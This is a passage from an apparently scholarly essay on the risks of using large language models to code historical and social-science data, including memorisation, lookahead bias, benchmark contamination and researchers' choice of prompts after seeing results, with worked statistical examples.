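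A model that had memorised a dataset would also reproduce its gaps. Denney and DiGiuseppe gave the models summaries of 37,709 terrorist attacks. Human coders had marked the type of attack as unknown in 11% of them, but JEV chose "unknown" for only 0.17%, and GPT-6 Luna and Qwen also hardly ever used it correctly. Denney and DiGiuseppe read JEV's result as weak evidence that it had not memorised the codes. The models also named a type of attack in thousands of cases that the human coders had marked as unknown.

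### A theory coded from its own book

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the power of the state and the power of society stay in balance. The book describes countries moving along these two dimensions but doesn't measure their positions. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four models rate 12 countries on both dimensions from 0 to 10 for each decade up to 2020, starting as early as 1789. This took about 1,600 calls and cost roughly $15.

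For each decade, the model first listed the main events and trends. The program then put the list into a second prompt, with a definition of each score band, and asked for the two numbers. The instructions warned against hindsight and assuming that a country was heading towards any particular outcome. But the second prompt also named Acemoglu and Robinson's book.

Songhori prints the full exchange with the model for the United Kingdom in 1829–1838. After listing events such as the Great Reform Act and the creation of the new London police, the model added a note that the book places Britain in the corridor, the book's name for that balance, during these years. The note was included with the list in the scoring prompt. The model then raised society's power from 6.5 to 7.5 and the state's from 7.5 to 8, and its explanation ended by citing balanced growth "within the corridor".

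Eleven of the 12 countries, all but Zambia, ended up where Songhori expected from the book. Songhori treats this as some evidence that the scale works across countries. But a model that only repeated the book's account of each country from memory would have produced much the same map, so the result doesn't support the theory. Removing the book's name from the prompt would be an easy improvement, although a model may still recognise the theory from its two dimensions.

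Songhori acknowledges a similar problem with V-Dem. The model's ratings of society followed V-Dem's index of civil society closely in some countries, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for China. But the models had almost certainly trained on V-Dem, so the comparison can't show whether the model measured society or recalled V-Dem's scores. The correlations were weaker for changes between decades (0.66 for China and 0.21 for the United Kingdom). The four models agreed moderately well with each other on those changes (an alpha of almost 0.7), but all four had probably learned from the same books.

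Translating the prompts for five of the countries into French, Chinese, Persian, Spanish and Arabic typically changed the scores by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. Songhori notes that the models often still wrote their lists of events in English, so they may have based the scores on mostly the same sources.

### Testing models on the Seshat databank

In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, presented in December 2024, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues used Seshat, the databank at the centre of the moralizing gods dispute, to test what models know about past societies. They turned about 36,000 Seshat codes, on 383 variables for some 600 polities, into multiple-choice questions. A typical question is whether a polity had writing in a given period. The possible answers are present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent, where "inferred" means that only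 indirect evidence exists.

Each code has a written justification and at least one reference. Outside specialists had reviewed 14,000 of the codes. Supervised research assistants had produced the rest, and from past experience the team expects review to change fewer than 5% of them.

The correct answer is "present" for 47% of the questions, so a model could score 47% by always giving that answer. Hauser and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers for each of the four options. Guessing at random or always giving the same answer would score 25% on this measure. Of the seven models, GPT-4 Turbo scored highest at 46% and Llama-3.1-8B lowest at 34%. GPT-4 Turbo's plain accuracy, listed on Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, was 53%, only six points better than always answering "present".

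Even when the test dropped the inferred categories and used only present and absent, the best score was 63%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4 Turbo got 96% on the high-school world history questions in MMLU, a widely used general test. A researcher who judged its knowledge of history by those questions would have greatly overestimated how well it knew the history in Seshat.

GPT-4 Turbo's scores also varied by place and time:

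| Cases | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Latin America | 49% |
| Europe | 44% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 43% |
| Oceania | 38% |
| 8000–6000 BCE | 55% |
| 1500–2000 CE | 39% |

The better scores for early periods are surprising, since much more evidence survives from recent ones. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the models handle the limited knowledge of early societies well but do poorly with the complexity of later ones. A model can probably answer many questions about a village of 7000 BCE from what was typical of the time, without knowing about that village. By 1500 CE, empires, city-states and bands of foragers could exist in the same century, so the date is much less informative. Part of the pattern may also come from the measure. For 10,000–8000 BCE, two models scored exactly 33.3%, the score for always giving the same answer if only three of the four options occur. Whatever the cause,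 an error rate that varies by period and region will distort any comparison between them.

These scores are out of date. Complexity Science Hub's *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?* described plans to test newer models such as OpenAI's o3, but Stanford's page still lists only the seven models from 2024. According to *Reasoning4Sciences*, a review from June 2026, researchers had not systematically tested reasoning models on historical tasks. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The best current models would very likely do much better than 46%. It is harder to guess how much of the regional gap remains, because that depends on what scholars have written as well as on the model.

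Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five tests of models' historical abilities. Scores collapsed when the models could not have seen the questions in training, and when the subject moved from Western to global history. Hutchinson concludes that historical reasoning remains beyond frontier models. The decipherments that Breen describes had already made this conclusion doubtful by late 2026, but the point about questions seen in training applies even more to stronger models.

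Contamination is a concern for Seshat too. The project had published many of its codes before 2024, and the low scores suggest that the models had not learned them well. Hauser and colleagues then released the whole set, with its justifications. They consider contamination less of a problem for their benchmark because it tests how well models retain facts. That is reasonable for a test of knowledge, but a researcher could no longer use a 2026 model's high score to judge how well it codes a polity that Seshat doesn't include.

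### Instability events in 571 polities

The Seshat team then tried using language models as coders because, according to Zsambok (2026) in *Persuasively Wrong*, filling the databank by hand takes years and many research assistants. Colleagues at the University of Hong Kong had hired more than 100 assistants for several years to build one archaeological database from Chinese excavation reports, and Seshat could not match that.

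The team had models list crisis events, such as assassinations, civil wars and rural uprisings, in 571 polities from the 31st century BCE to the 21st century CE. Reddish (2026) writes in *The Feverish Library* that the team wanted to identify "disintegrative" or crisis phases in past states. *Unravelling Hallucinations* (Holder 2026), a research assistant's account, covers the results and the work that people then had to do to check them. The titles of the three accounts, including Reddish's subtitle "how (not) to do history with LLMs", suggest that the results disappointed the team.

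Events that a model recalls from memory take a lot of work to check. If the model lists a peasant revolt in a minor kingdom and gives no source, the checker must search the specialist literature, and finding nothing doesn't prove that the revolt never happened. If the model wrongly codes writing as absent from a society, that error is much easier to refute, because one inscription is enough.

A model could produce misleading data even if it invented nothing. Suppose two kingdoms each had 20 uprisings in a century. Chronicles describe 15 of them in the first kingdom and 3 in the second, and the model recalls all of those. The first kingdom will seem five times as unstable. Large states with many scribes leave more chronicles, so in a full dataset instability would appear to grow with the size of the state, much as belief in moralizing gods appeared to begin with writing. A specialist using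 the same sources would notice that the second kingdom has only one short chronicle, and could mark its count as unreliable.

### Societies with few records

When a model has almost no information about a society, it may base its answer on a better-documented society nearby or of the same type. Historians also reason by analogy, and the answer is often right, but counting it as a separate observation in an analysis is harmful.

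Suppose that only 12 polities have good records, six large and six small, and that four of the large ones and two of the small ones have some trait. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four (chi-square 1.33), so it is not statistically significant. Each of the 12 also has four poorly documented neighbours of similar size, and the model gives each neighbour the same code as the polity it resembles. The table now has 60 rows, and 20 of the 30 large polities and 10 of the 30 small ones are coded as having the trait. The chi-square rises to 6.67, which would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if the rows were independent. The proportions are unchanged, and the 48 added rows contain no new information about the trait.

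When a language model codes a society from memory, it may base its answers on other societies, so its codes may not be independent. Anthropologists have known a version of this since the nineteenth century as Galton's problem, in which neighbouring societies borrow from each other and so are not independent cases. Researchers can partly allow for borrowing by treating neighbours as a group. This may not work for a model's codes, because researchers don't know which societies the model used as patterns for others, and a pattern may be a famous empire on another continent.

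Seshat's coders also rely on analogy, as they did for religion in the Paris Basin. But they enter such a code as "inferred absent" and give a reason, so an analyst can drop every inferred code and rerun the test. In the table of 60 polities, this would leave the 12 with good records and the result that nobody would report. If a model had filled the table from memory and marked every code only "present" or "absent", the analyst could not tell which 12 had good records.

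## Models that already know the outcome or the theory

A document limits what a model can plausibly write about a case, but the model still has the knowledge it gained in training. For example, a model that codes a diplomat's report from 1788 was also trained on texts about 1789. This can cause lookahead bias, the distortion that arises when a model judges a past moment using knowledge of what happened afterwards.

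### Rating a regime before it falls

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether instability leads regimes to collapse. She picks 100 regimes and one year for each. Fifty collapsed the following year and 50 did not. She gives a model the ambassadors' dispatches from each regime's chosen year and asks it to rate the regime's instability from 0 to 10.

A typical dispatch mentions that the army's pay is two months late, that there have been bread riots in two towns and that the finance minister has resigned. A reader who didn't know what came next might reasonably score this as a 4 or a 7. A model that connects the country and year with a famous revolution will probably lean towards 7, and it can justify the score by pointing to the unpaid troops.

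Suppose the dispatches contain no real warning, so a reader without hindsight would give both groups an average rating of 5, with a standard deviation of 2. The model has memorized the collapse of 30 of the 50 doomed regimes and rates those two points higher, so the doomed group averages 6.2 and the survivors 5. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, so the researcher would report that instability predicts collapse. As with the unclear reports of army killings, checking the ratings against the dispatches would not expose the problem.

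Historians who read the same dispatches also know what happened next. But a project can try to find human coders who have never heard of a particular regime, while a language model has read about nearly all of them.

Hindsight is invisible in numerical ratings but sometimes shows in free text. Ludwig and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sarkar and Vafa asked Llama 2 to predict the risks ahead from transcripts of companies' earnings calls from September to November 2019. The model mentioned Covid-19 in more than 25% of cases.

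An obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore later events. Ludwig and colleagues tested this on 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. GPT-4o predicted from a bill's description whether it would pass, and was right for 91.2% of bills in the House and 92.5% in the Senate. This accuracy is weaker evidence that the model remembered the outcomes than it looks, because only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate. Predicting that every bill would fail would have been right 92.6% and 94.0% of the time.

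Their other test is more convincing. Given the first half of a description, GPT-4o completed 344 of them word for word, so it had almost certainly seen those bills in training. With an instruction to consider nothing after the date of introduction, it still completed 330. For financial headlines from 2019, the count rose from 60 to 73 with the instruction. But a bill's description already existed on the day of its introduction, so a model that followed the instruction could still complete it, and these counts don't test whether the instruction blocks knowledge of later events.

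Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu provide better evidence on that point. They asked models for past values of economic and financial variables. According to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, the models often reproduced the values almost exactly, and instructions to respect a historical boundary did not prevent this.

### A clock for writing systems

Knowledge of dates can also enter coding that seems unrelated to time. In an April 2026 study of the world's writing systems, Claude coded 300 scripts and notation systems on 50 yes-or-no features, such as whether a script has curved strokes, runs from top to bottom or mainly served an elite. The study also links scripts to their parents in a family tree with 259 connections. It then applies the idea of a molecular clock from biology. If features change at a roughly steady rate, the number of differences between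 a script and its parent should show how long ago they split.

The estimated rate was 0.226 changes per feature per thousand years, with a 95% interval from 0.034 to 1.22. For the 246 parent-child pairs with known dates, the clock's estimates had a correlation of 0.959 with the archaeological dates (R² = 0.919). A correlation can be high even when estimates are consistently too early or too late, and the clock was wrong by 979 years on average. The author presents it as a tool for finding unusual cases, not for dating scripts.

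The author also notes a possible circularity. Claude's training data include the dates of writing systems, and those dates may have influenced how it coded the features. If so, the clock would recover dates already reflected in the coding.

For example, suppose two daughter scripts each differ from their parents on 10 of the 50 features, although one split off 500 years after its parent arose and the other 2,000 years after. The number of differences doesn't grow with time, so there is no clock. Good sources settle 30 of the features, and each daughter differs from its parent on 6 of those. For the other 20, the model predicts values from the script's date. It predicts 1 difference for the script that split off after 500 years and 9 for the other. The coded totals are therefore 7 and 15, which falsely suggest a clock.

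The author gives four reasons to think this did not happen:

- the definitions of the features make no reference to date
- the clock fails where political power intervened in a script's history
- two people who did not know the dates coded 40 of the scripts and agreed closely with Claude
- a check of each feature separately found only one with poor agreement

A feature's values can depend on time even if its definition doesn't mention it. One feature records a digital writing medium, which no ancient script had, and another records clay. These two probably do little harm, since the study finds that the medium rarely changes between parent and child scripts and so adds little to the differences that drive the clock. Features of a script's social setting are more worrying because they change about six times as fast as technical features, and a model can often guess them from the period. For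 a script known only to be 4,000 years old, for example, "elite users" is a safe guess.

The author reran the analysis without nine features that describe political context or a script's origin and transmission.

| Features used | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.919 | 979 years |
| Without 3 on political context | 0.917 | not given |
| Without 6 on origin and transmission | 0.924 | 849 years |
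| Without all 9 | 0.843 | 1,539 years |

Dropping either group makes almost no difference, but dropping both raises the average error by 57%. The author concludes that neither group alone contaminates the result. But the same would happen if both groups contained the same information about dates, because either could replace the other. The R² of 0.843 is still high, so the nine features don't explain most of the clock. Removing features also doesn't test how Claude filled in the remaining 41.

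**Failure under political intervention.** The author argues that if Claude had simply inferred the features from the dates, the clock would be equally accurate for all scripts. Instead, it was wrong by 1,110 years on average for scripts with a political intervention in their history and by 879 years for the others. This difference is too modest to call a failure. The R² was higher in the intervention group, at 0.957 against 0.876. The author attributes this to that group's narrower range of dates, although a narrower range normally lowers a correlation.

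The argument also excludes only a crude kind of circularity, in which dates alone determine the codes. A model trained on text about the history of writing will have encountered the fact that the Turkish state ordered the switch from the Arabic alphabet to a Latin one in 1928. It could reproduce both the general rule and its famous exceptions from its training data.

The strength of intervention had a rank correlation of 0.556 with the clock's error. The correlation falls to 0.257 without the 71 cases of stimulus diffusion, in which people who have seen writing elsewhere invent a script of their own. Such scripts differ from their supposed parents almost by definition.

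The comparison with **blind human coders** is the strongest of the four. The two coders did not know the dates or the political context, and their sample covered different eras, types of script and kinds of intervention. Claude agreed with the coders (Cohen's kappa 0.929) more than they agreed with each other (0.877), as one would expect if all three made mostly unrelated mistakes and Claude made the fewest.

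If about half of the codes were "present", a kappa of 0.929 would mean disagreement on roughly two of the 50 features per script. At the estimated rate, about 11 features change every thousand years, so two doubtful codes per script are too few to create most of the clock, at least among these 40 scripts.

But the coders were psychologists with no expertise in writing systems. They are very unlikely to have known from memory how Jurchen characters were built, so they must have worked from descriptions or images, and their codes are only as independent as that material. Coders can also tell that some scripts are old by looking at them. Most people recognize Egyptian hieroglyphs as ancient, even if the coding sheet omits their age. The author would still like specialists to recode all the scripts blind.

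The coders made 2,000 judgements, one for each of 50 features in 40 scripts, so their work did not cover the dates, the family tree or the intervention scores. Claude built the database and graded the evidence for each link in the tree, and the author acknowledges that nobody has independently verified those grades. Neither the four defences nor the study's list of limitations mentions a check of the dates or the intervention scores.

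This gap matters because the clock compares features with dates. If Claude wrongly believes that an obscure script is late, it may give the script both a late date and late features. These matching errors make the clock look more reliable than it is. A blind check of the features alone would find some of the wrong features but none of the wrong dates.

Only curved strokes showed poor agreement, with a kappa of −0.04 even though the coders gave the same answer 92.9% of the time. Nearly all scripts have the same value for this feature, so coders would agree about 93% of the time by chance, and the author is right to treat the low kappa as a quirk of the statistic. The other features showed good agreement, but as with the 200 polities, agreement alone doesn't rule out errors that correlate with the dates.

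The feature codes are probably good for the scripts in the sample, and the clock may well be real. The claim that politics breaks the clock has weaker support, because it also depends on intervention scores that have no reported blind check.

### The no-training-leakage condition

Ludwig and colleagues give a formal condition for trusting a model's record at prediction. In words, learning that a text is in the researcher's sample should not change the odds that it was in the model's training data, or if it does, the change should be unrelated to how well the model performs. In symbols, the condition is

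E[ Σ D × ( P(T | D = 1) / P(T) − 1 ) × loss ] = 0.

The sum runs over all relevant texts. D is 1 if the researcher collected the text and 0 otherwise. T is whether the text is in the training data. P(T) is the probability of that status without knowing whether the researcher collected the text, and P(T | D = 1) is the probability given that she did. The loss is the size of the model's error on the text.

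Suppose half of all relevant texts were in the training data, and the model gets 10% of those wrong and 40% of the rest. Its true error rate is 25%. The researcher collects well-known texts, so 80% of her sample was in the training data, and she measures an error rate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. The term in brackets is 0.8 / 0.5 − 1 = 0.6 for texts in the training data and 0.2 / 0.5 − 1 = −0.6 for the others. The average of the whole expression is 0.5 × 0.6 × 10% − 0.5 × 0.6 × 40% = −9 points, the measured error rate minus the true one.

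Ludwig and colleagues describe several ways to meet the condition. A researcher can use a model with fixed, published weights and test it on texts written after the weights came out. She can also use confidential, unpublished documents, or draw a random sample from a known collection. If she studies a complete population, the condition holds trivially because she isn't generalising to other texts. Ludwig and colleagues add that she can then draw only descriptive conclusions about that population.

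Historians can often meet this condition while the model still has hindsight. A researcher who codes every regime on a fixed list has a complete population. Dispatches from a newly opened archive were never in any training data, but textbooks describe the revolution that followed them. The condition concerns whether the model saw the text, and a model that never saw it can still know the outcome. In Ludwig and colleagues' example of confidential documents, a model predicts pretrial release from case notes, which avoids this problem if the release decisions are also unpublished.

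For regressions on a model's labels, their framework separates the bias due to leakage from the bias due to errors in the labels, and it counts hindsight as a label error. An instability rating that is two points too high because the model was trained on text about the collapse is a differential error. Measuring that error takes a careful reader who doesn't know about the collapse.

### Measuring what a model remembers

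Most research on lookahead bias comes from finance, where it can make a trading strategy look profitable when tested on past data. Gao and colleagues measure how likely a model is to contain information about an outcome by prompting it without supporting text. They give Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and stock ticker, along with a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day, also allowing the answer "unknown". Their measure, lookahead propensity, is the sum of the probabilities the model assigns to "up" and "down".

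On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose about 318%. Given only the company's name and the date, the model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up". If a researcher gave it the headline about the loan and asked for a forecast, they could not tell whether the forecast was based on the headline or on a memorized price.

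About 23% of the company-days up to 2023 had a propensity of 0.95 or more, while for 42% the model put nearly all the probability on "unknown". The model's training data end in December 2023, and for 7,806 company-days in 2024 the propensity never exceeded 0.0001. This is very good evidence that the measure detects memory.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether memory affects forecasts made from text. The model read 91,357 headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023 and judged each one good, neutral or bad for the share price. One step up this scale went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher where the propensity was 0, and 0.30 points higher where it was 1. When the propensity rose by one standard deviation, the effect of the model's judgement grew by about 32% of its overall size. In a similar test with earnings calls and companies' investment spending, the figure was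 12%, with weaker statistical support (t = 2.01).

Dramatic news could also explain this amplification. A model is most likely to remember days with dramatic news, and dramatic headlines may predict returns better even for a reader who doesn't remember them. Gao and colleagues report that the amplification was no longer significant in 2024, but the propensity was almost zero for every company that year, so there was hardly any variation to test. The headlines themselves still predicted returns in 2024, so memory did not account for all of the model's skill.

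A historian could ask the same recall question before coding the dispatches. She would give the model only the regime's name and the year, and ask whether the government fell in the next year, with yes, no or unknown as the possible answers. If regimes that fell get higher instability ratings only where the model recalls their fall, she has reason to suspect hindsight. This is not proof, because famous collapses, which the model is more likely to recall, may also have given more warning.

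She has no equivalent of the 2024 data, though, because no new regimes from the 1840s will appear after a model's training cutoff, as new prices do. Testing a model on recent events, as Weidmann and colleagues did with V-Dem's ratings for 2023, shows how it codes cases whose outcome it can't know, but doesn't measure hindsight about 1848. The propensity is also likely to be highest for famous states and lowest for obscure ones, so hindsight would distort some parts of a historical dataset much more than others.

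### Models that stop at a date

A more direct solution is to train a model only on text from before the period it will judge. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built ChronoGPT-Instruct, with a separate model for each yearly cutoff from 1999 to 2024. To check for leaks of later text, they gave the models unfinished sentences about major events, such as the 2020 pandemic. Together, the models correctly completed 76 of 80 sentences about events before their cutoffs and 0 of 76 about events after them.

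These models are much weaker than ordinary ones. Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a comparable commercial model, was trained on about 31 times as much text, and an automatic judge preferred ChronoGPT's answers to Qwen's in only 13% to 17% of comparisons. He, Lv and colleagues also had the models pick shares from news headlines between 2007 and 2023, using for each year a model trained on no text from that year. They compared the results using the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's return by how much the return varies. The ratio was 0.95 for ChronoGPT, 1.53 for Qwen and 1.76 for the larger Llama-3.2-3B.

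Since 0.95 is 54% of 1.76, He, Lv and colleagues conclude that at least 54% of the apparent skill does not depend on lookahead. The difference could come from hindsight or from ChronoGPT's weaker language ability, and this comparison can't separate the two.

Comparing models from the same series is fairer. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models of equal size on about 100 billion tokens of text each, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They filtered web pages by the date a crawler collected them, which guarantees that no later text got in. On 61,290 headlines, the models whose training data ended before the year in question reached a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. The 2024 model, whose training data included the outcomes, reached 3.65 on the same headlines. By this comparison, about 88% of the 2024 model's performance did not depend on hindsight.

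Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) of return per standard deviation. They regressed returns on the earlier model's judgement and on the difference between the 2024 model's judgement and the earlier one's. But any second model whose mistakes differed from the first's would tend to get a positive coefficient on the difference, even without knowledge of the future. The premium may therefore overstate the effect, and the two Sharpe ratios are the better guide.

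For most historians, neither series goes back far enough. A model whose training data ends in 1999 has still been trained on accounts of the regimes that fell before then. To rate the France of 1788 without hindsight, a researcher would need a model trained only on text written by 1788. Crawl dates don't help, because a web page collected in 2013 may describe any century. Far less digitised text survives from before 1788 than the 100 billion tokens used to train each DatedGPT model, so such a model would probably be much worse than a modern one at reading the dispatches.

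A training cutoff also doesn't remove knowledge from before the cutoff. The training data of a model with a 1999 cutoff would include when cuneiform arose and when Turkey changed its alphabet, so that model could not have settled the question about the writing-systems clock. The data would also include the theories that political scientists and historians had proposed by then.

### Adjusting a model that knows too much

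Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model as it is and correct its answers as it writes them. They train one small model on the material to forget, such as news after a certain date, and another on material to keep. At each step, they adjust the large model's score for every possible next token:

adjusted score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score).

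The number α sets the strength of the correction. The method multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the keep model's probability to the forget model's, raised to the power α, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the large model gives "collapse" a probability of 0.6 and "reform" 0.4. The forget model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and the keep model 0.4 and 0.6. With α = 1, "collapse" gets 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.3 and "reform" gets 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.2. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. A second version bans the tokens for which the forget model's probability is highest relative to the keep model's.

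Merchant and Levy tested this on 41 company mergers that the large model, Gemma 3 27B, remembered and a smaller version did not. They asked the model, as if at the end of the year before each merger, which companies the buyer might consider acquiring. The adjustment significantly reduced how often Gemma named the real target. Gemma's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 77.94 to 77.58 with the formula and to 75.09 with the ban.

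The method takes little compute, but the researcher has to supply the material to forget, which is manageable for 41 mergers and much harder for everything that happened after 1788. If the small models expect a different format from the large one, the correction also turns into noise. In the merger test, the model's memory was visible when it named a company, but in an instability rating it would show only as a 7 where a 5 would have been fairer. The method would help there only if the two small models preferred different digits. Merchant and Levy did not test ratings of this kind.

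### Masking names and dates

Masking means removing the details that tell a model which case it is reading about. A researcher might replace "Louis XVI" with "the ruler" and "1788" with "this year", then ask the model to rate instability. Masking takes little effort and works with any model. Gao and colleagues call it useful but partial because it leaves some cues in place, and Ludwig and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious what to mask in a description of a bill.

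In historical documents, the details that identify an event are often the important ones. In 1788 the French king agreed to summon the Estates General, which had last met in 1614. A masked dispatch might say that the ruler has called an assembly that has not met for more than 170 years, and a model trained on any history of the Revolution could still recognise the event. If the researcher deletes the sentence, she loses the document's best evidence of instability.

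Masking also removes context that a fair reader would use. A march of 10,000 people is small in a city of a million and enormous in a town of 30,000, but a reader can no longer tell from the masked text which it was. So when masking changes a rating, the reason may be that the model can't use hindsight, that it lacks context it needs, or both.

Suppose the dispatches do contain some warning, and a careful reader without hindsight would rate the doomed regimes 1 point higher than the survivors.

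| Version of the dispatches | What the model uses | Gap in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reader without hindsight | The warning in the text | 1.0 |
| Unmasked | The warning and its memory of the outcome | 2.2 |
| Masked | Half of the warning | 0.5 |

The researcher sees only the last two rows. If masking hides the identity of every regime and the lost context only weakens the signal, the true gap lies between 0.5 and 2.2. If the model still recognises some regimes, even the masked gap may be too large. She can check this by asking the model to name the country and year of each masked dispatch and looking separately at the dispatches it can't identify. These will mostly be about obscure regimes, so the result may not hold for famous ones.

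Masking doesn't stop a model from applying a theory it has learned. Many historians argue that states break down when they run out of money. A model that has absorbed this view may give a high instability rating to any regime that pays its soldiers late, whether or not it can identify the regime. Any link the researcher then finds between late pay and instability is partly circular, and a date limit wouldn't have prevented this either.

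## Choosing the model and prompt after seeing the results

A researcher's own expectations can also enter the data. Suppose the researcher who studies regime collapse runs her first prompt on the dispatches and finds no difference between the doomed regimes and the survivors. She decides the prompt was too vague and adds a sentence about unpaid soldiers, but the difference is small. She then switches to a newer model, and the doomed regimes score higher, with a p-value of 0.03. She believes she has finally found a setup that measures instability properly, and publishes its ratings.

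Each change to the setup was defensible, but the researcher stopped only when the ratings agreed with her hypothesis. If the first prompt had produced the difference she expected, she would have kept it, even if its wording was vague. A model's errors change from one setup to the next, so the version she kept was likely to be one whose errors favored the hypothesis. Her hypothesis therefore influenced the data, although no prompt mentioned it.

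### What there is to choose

A researcher chooses a model, the wording of the prompt and any examples to include. She also chooses settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects each token, and decides whether to send the texts one at a time or in batches. Finally, she decides how to turn replies into categories, such as whether "Mostly calm, with some unrest" becomes a 3, a 5 or a missing value.

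Choices that look trivial can change the results. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, had models judge whether people or AI had written 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none as AI-written when it received them one at a time, but 13 when it received them in groups of ten. In demonstrations on business texts, Camuffo and colleagues found that minor design choices moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

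Trying one model or prompt after another resembles p-hacking, in which a researcher varies the analysis of a finished dataset until the p-value falls below 0.05. The researcher might drop outliers, add variables or look only at a subgroup. A reader who suspects p-hacking can download the data and rerun the analysis without the odd exclusions. If the researcher instead chose the model and prompt after seeing the results, the problem is in the data, and the analysis may be flawless. Rerunning the published prompt on the same model will probably give much the same labels, so the result will look reproducible. To expose the problem, someone has to code the texts again with other models or prompts. If a researcher both selects the labels this way and p-hacks the analysis, the distortions add up.

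### Risk and feasibility

Baumann and colleagues call it LLM hacking when choices about the model and prompt lead to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it. They define a configuration φ as one complete set of choices, and Φ as the set of all reasonable configurations. The true result is θ*, for example "no difference between the groups", and θ̂(φ) is the result a researcher gets with configuration φ. LLM hacking occurs when the two differ:

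L(φ) = 1 if θ̂(φ) ≠ θ*, and 0 otherwise.

The risk is the probability that a researcher who picks a reasonable configuration at random reaches a wrong conclusion:

risk = E[L(φ)], with φ drawn at random from Φ.

Feasibility concerns a particular wrong result, θ′, that someone might want:

F(θ′) = 1 if at least one φ in Φ gives θ̂(φ) = θ′, and 0 otherwise.

If 9 of 90 configurations of model and prompt show a difference that doesn't exist, a researcher who picks one at random has a 10% risk of a false finding, while a researcher who tries all 90 is certain to get one.

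### Repeating 37 coding tasks

Baumann and colleagues measured both quantities on 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies. They ran 18 models with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. To get 2,361 hypotheses, they split the texts of each task into two groups and asked whether a label was more common in one. For example, they compared how often Conservative and Labour manifestos took right-wing economic positions. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and another on the model's labels, and counted the model's conclusion as wrong if the two disagreed on statistical significance or direction.

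The table gives results for four of the models, and for labels assigned at random.

| Labels from | Overall risk | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random assignment | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels show a difference and those where they don't, so it is not a forecast of the share of published findings that are wrong.

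Random labels rarely produced a false difference, but labels from even the best models did so for about a quarter of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. One would expect this pattern from differential error. Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a difference, its estimated size was off by 41% on average.

High accuracy did not prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, a configuration with a weighted F1 of 0.93 still had a 50% risk of producing one. The risk was also unrelated to how well the human coders had agreed with each other.

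Deliberate manipulation would have been easy. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one configuration produced a significant difference. For 98.1% of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one configuration missed it, and for 68.3%, at least one reversed it. Even among the seven best models, at least one configuration produced a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

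With GPT-4o and a randomly chosen prompt, a significant difference appeared in 68% of cases where one existed and in 26% of cases where none did, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.68 / 0.26, or about 2.6. If a researcher instead tries every configuration and keeps any significant difference, the probabilities are at least 96% and 94%, and the ratio is between 1.02 and 1.06. Her finding is then almost no evidence that the difference exists, much as if she had filled in the table from the theory.

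### Why prompts matter little on average

Conclusions were least reliable when the p-value from the human labels was close to the significance threshold of 0.05, where the risk of a false difference approached 70%. Some of these errors are unavoidable, since a few changed labels can move a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04, and a second team of human coders would also reverse some of these results. But Baumann and colleagues found that errors remained common far from the threshold.

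Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt engineering accounts for less than 1% of the explained variance in LLM hacking, while Fang and colleagues say prompt design is often the most consequential decision in model annotation. The two statements are compatible because the 1% figure is narrow. The regression behind it explains only 15.4% of the variance in errors, and the 1% is a share of that. It covers whether the prompt contains examples and whether it is detailed or brief, but not the effect of rephrasing. The regression also includes accuracy as a separate factor, so if a better prompt helps by making the labels more accurate, that benefit counts towards accuracy.

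Even if the true figure were zero, results could still be easy to manipulate. Suppose there are 100 hypotheses with no real difference. Prompt A creates a false difference for hypotheses 1 to 30, and prompt B for hypotheses 31 to 60. Both have an error rate of 30%, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variance in risk. Yet a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the results can get a false finding for 60 of the 100.

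### How far to trust the risk figures

The human labels in this comparison contain errors too. Baumann and colleagues treat them as the truth after removing texts on which the coders disagreed, but for many of the tasks only one person had labelled each text. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the model's instructions to two more people and attributing the mistakes they share with the model to ambiguity in the task. Removing disputed texts also leaves an easier set than researchers usually face, so the true risk could be higher than Baumann and colleagues estimate.

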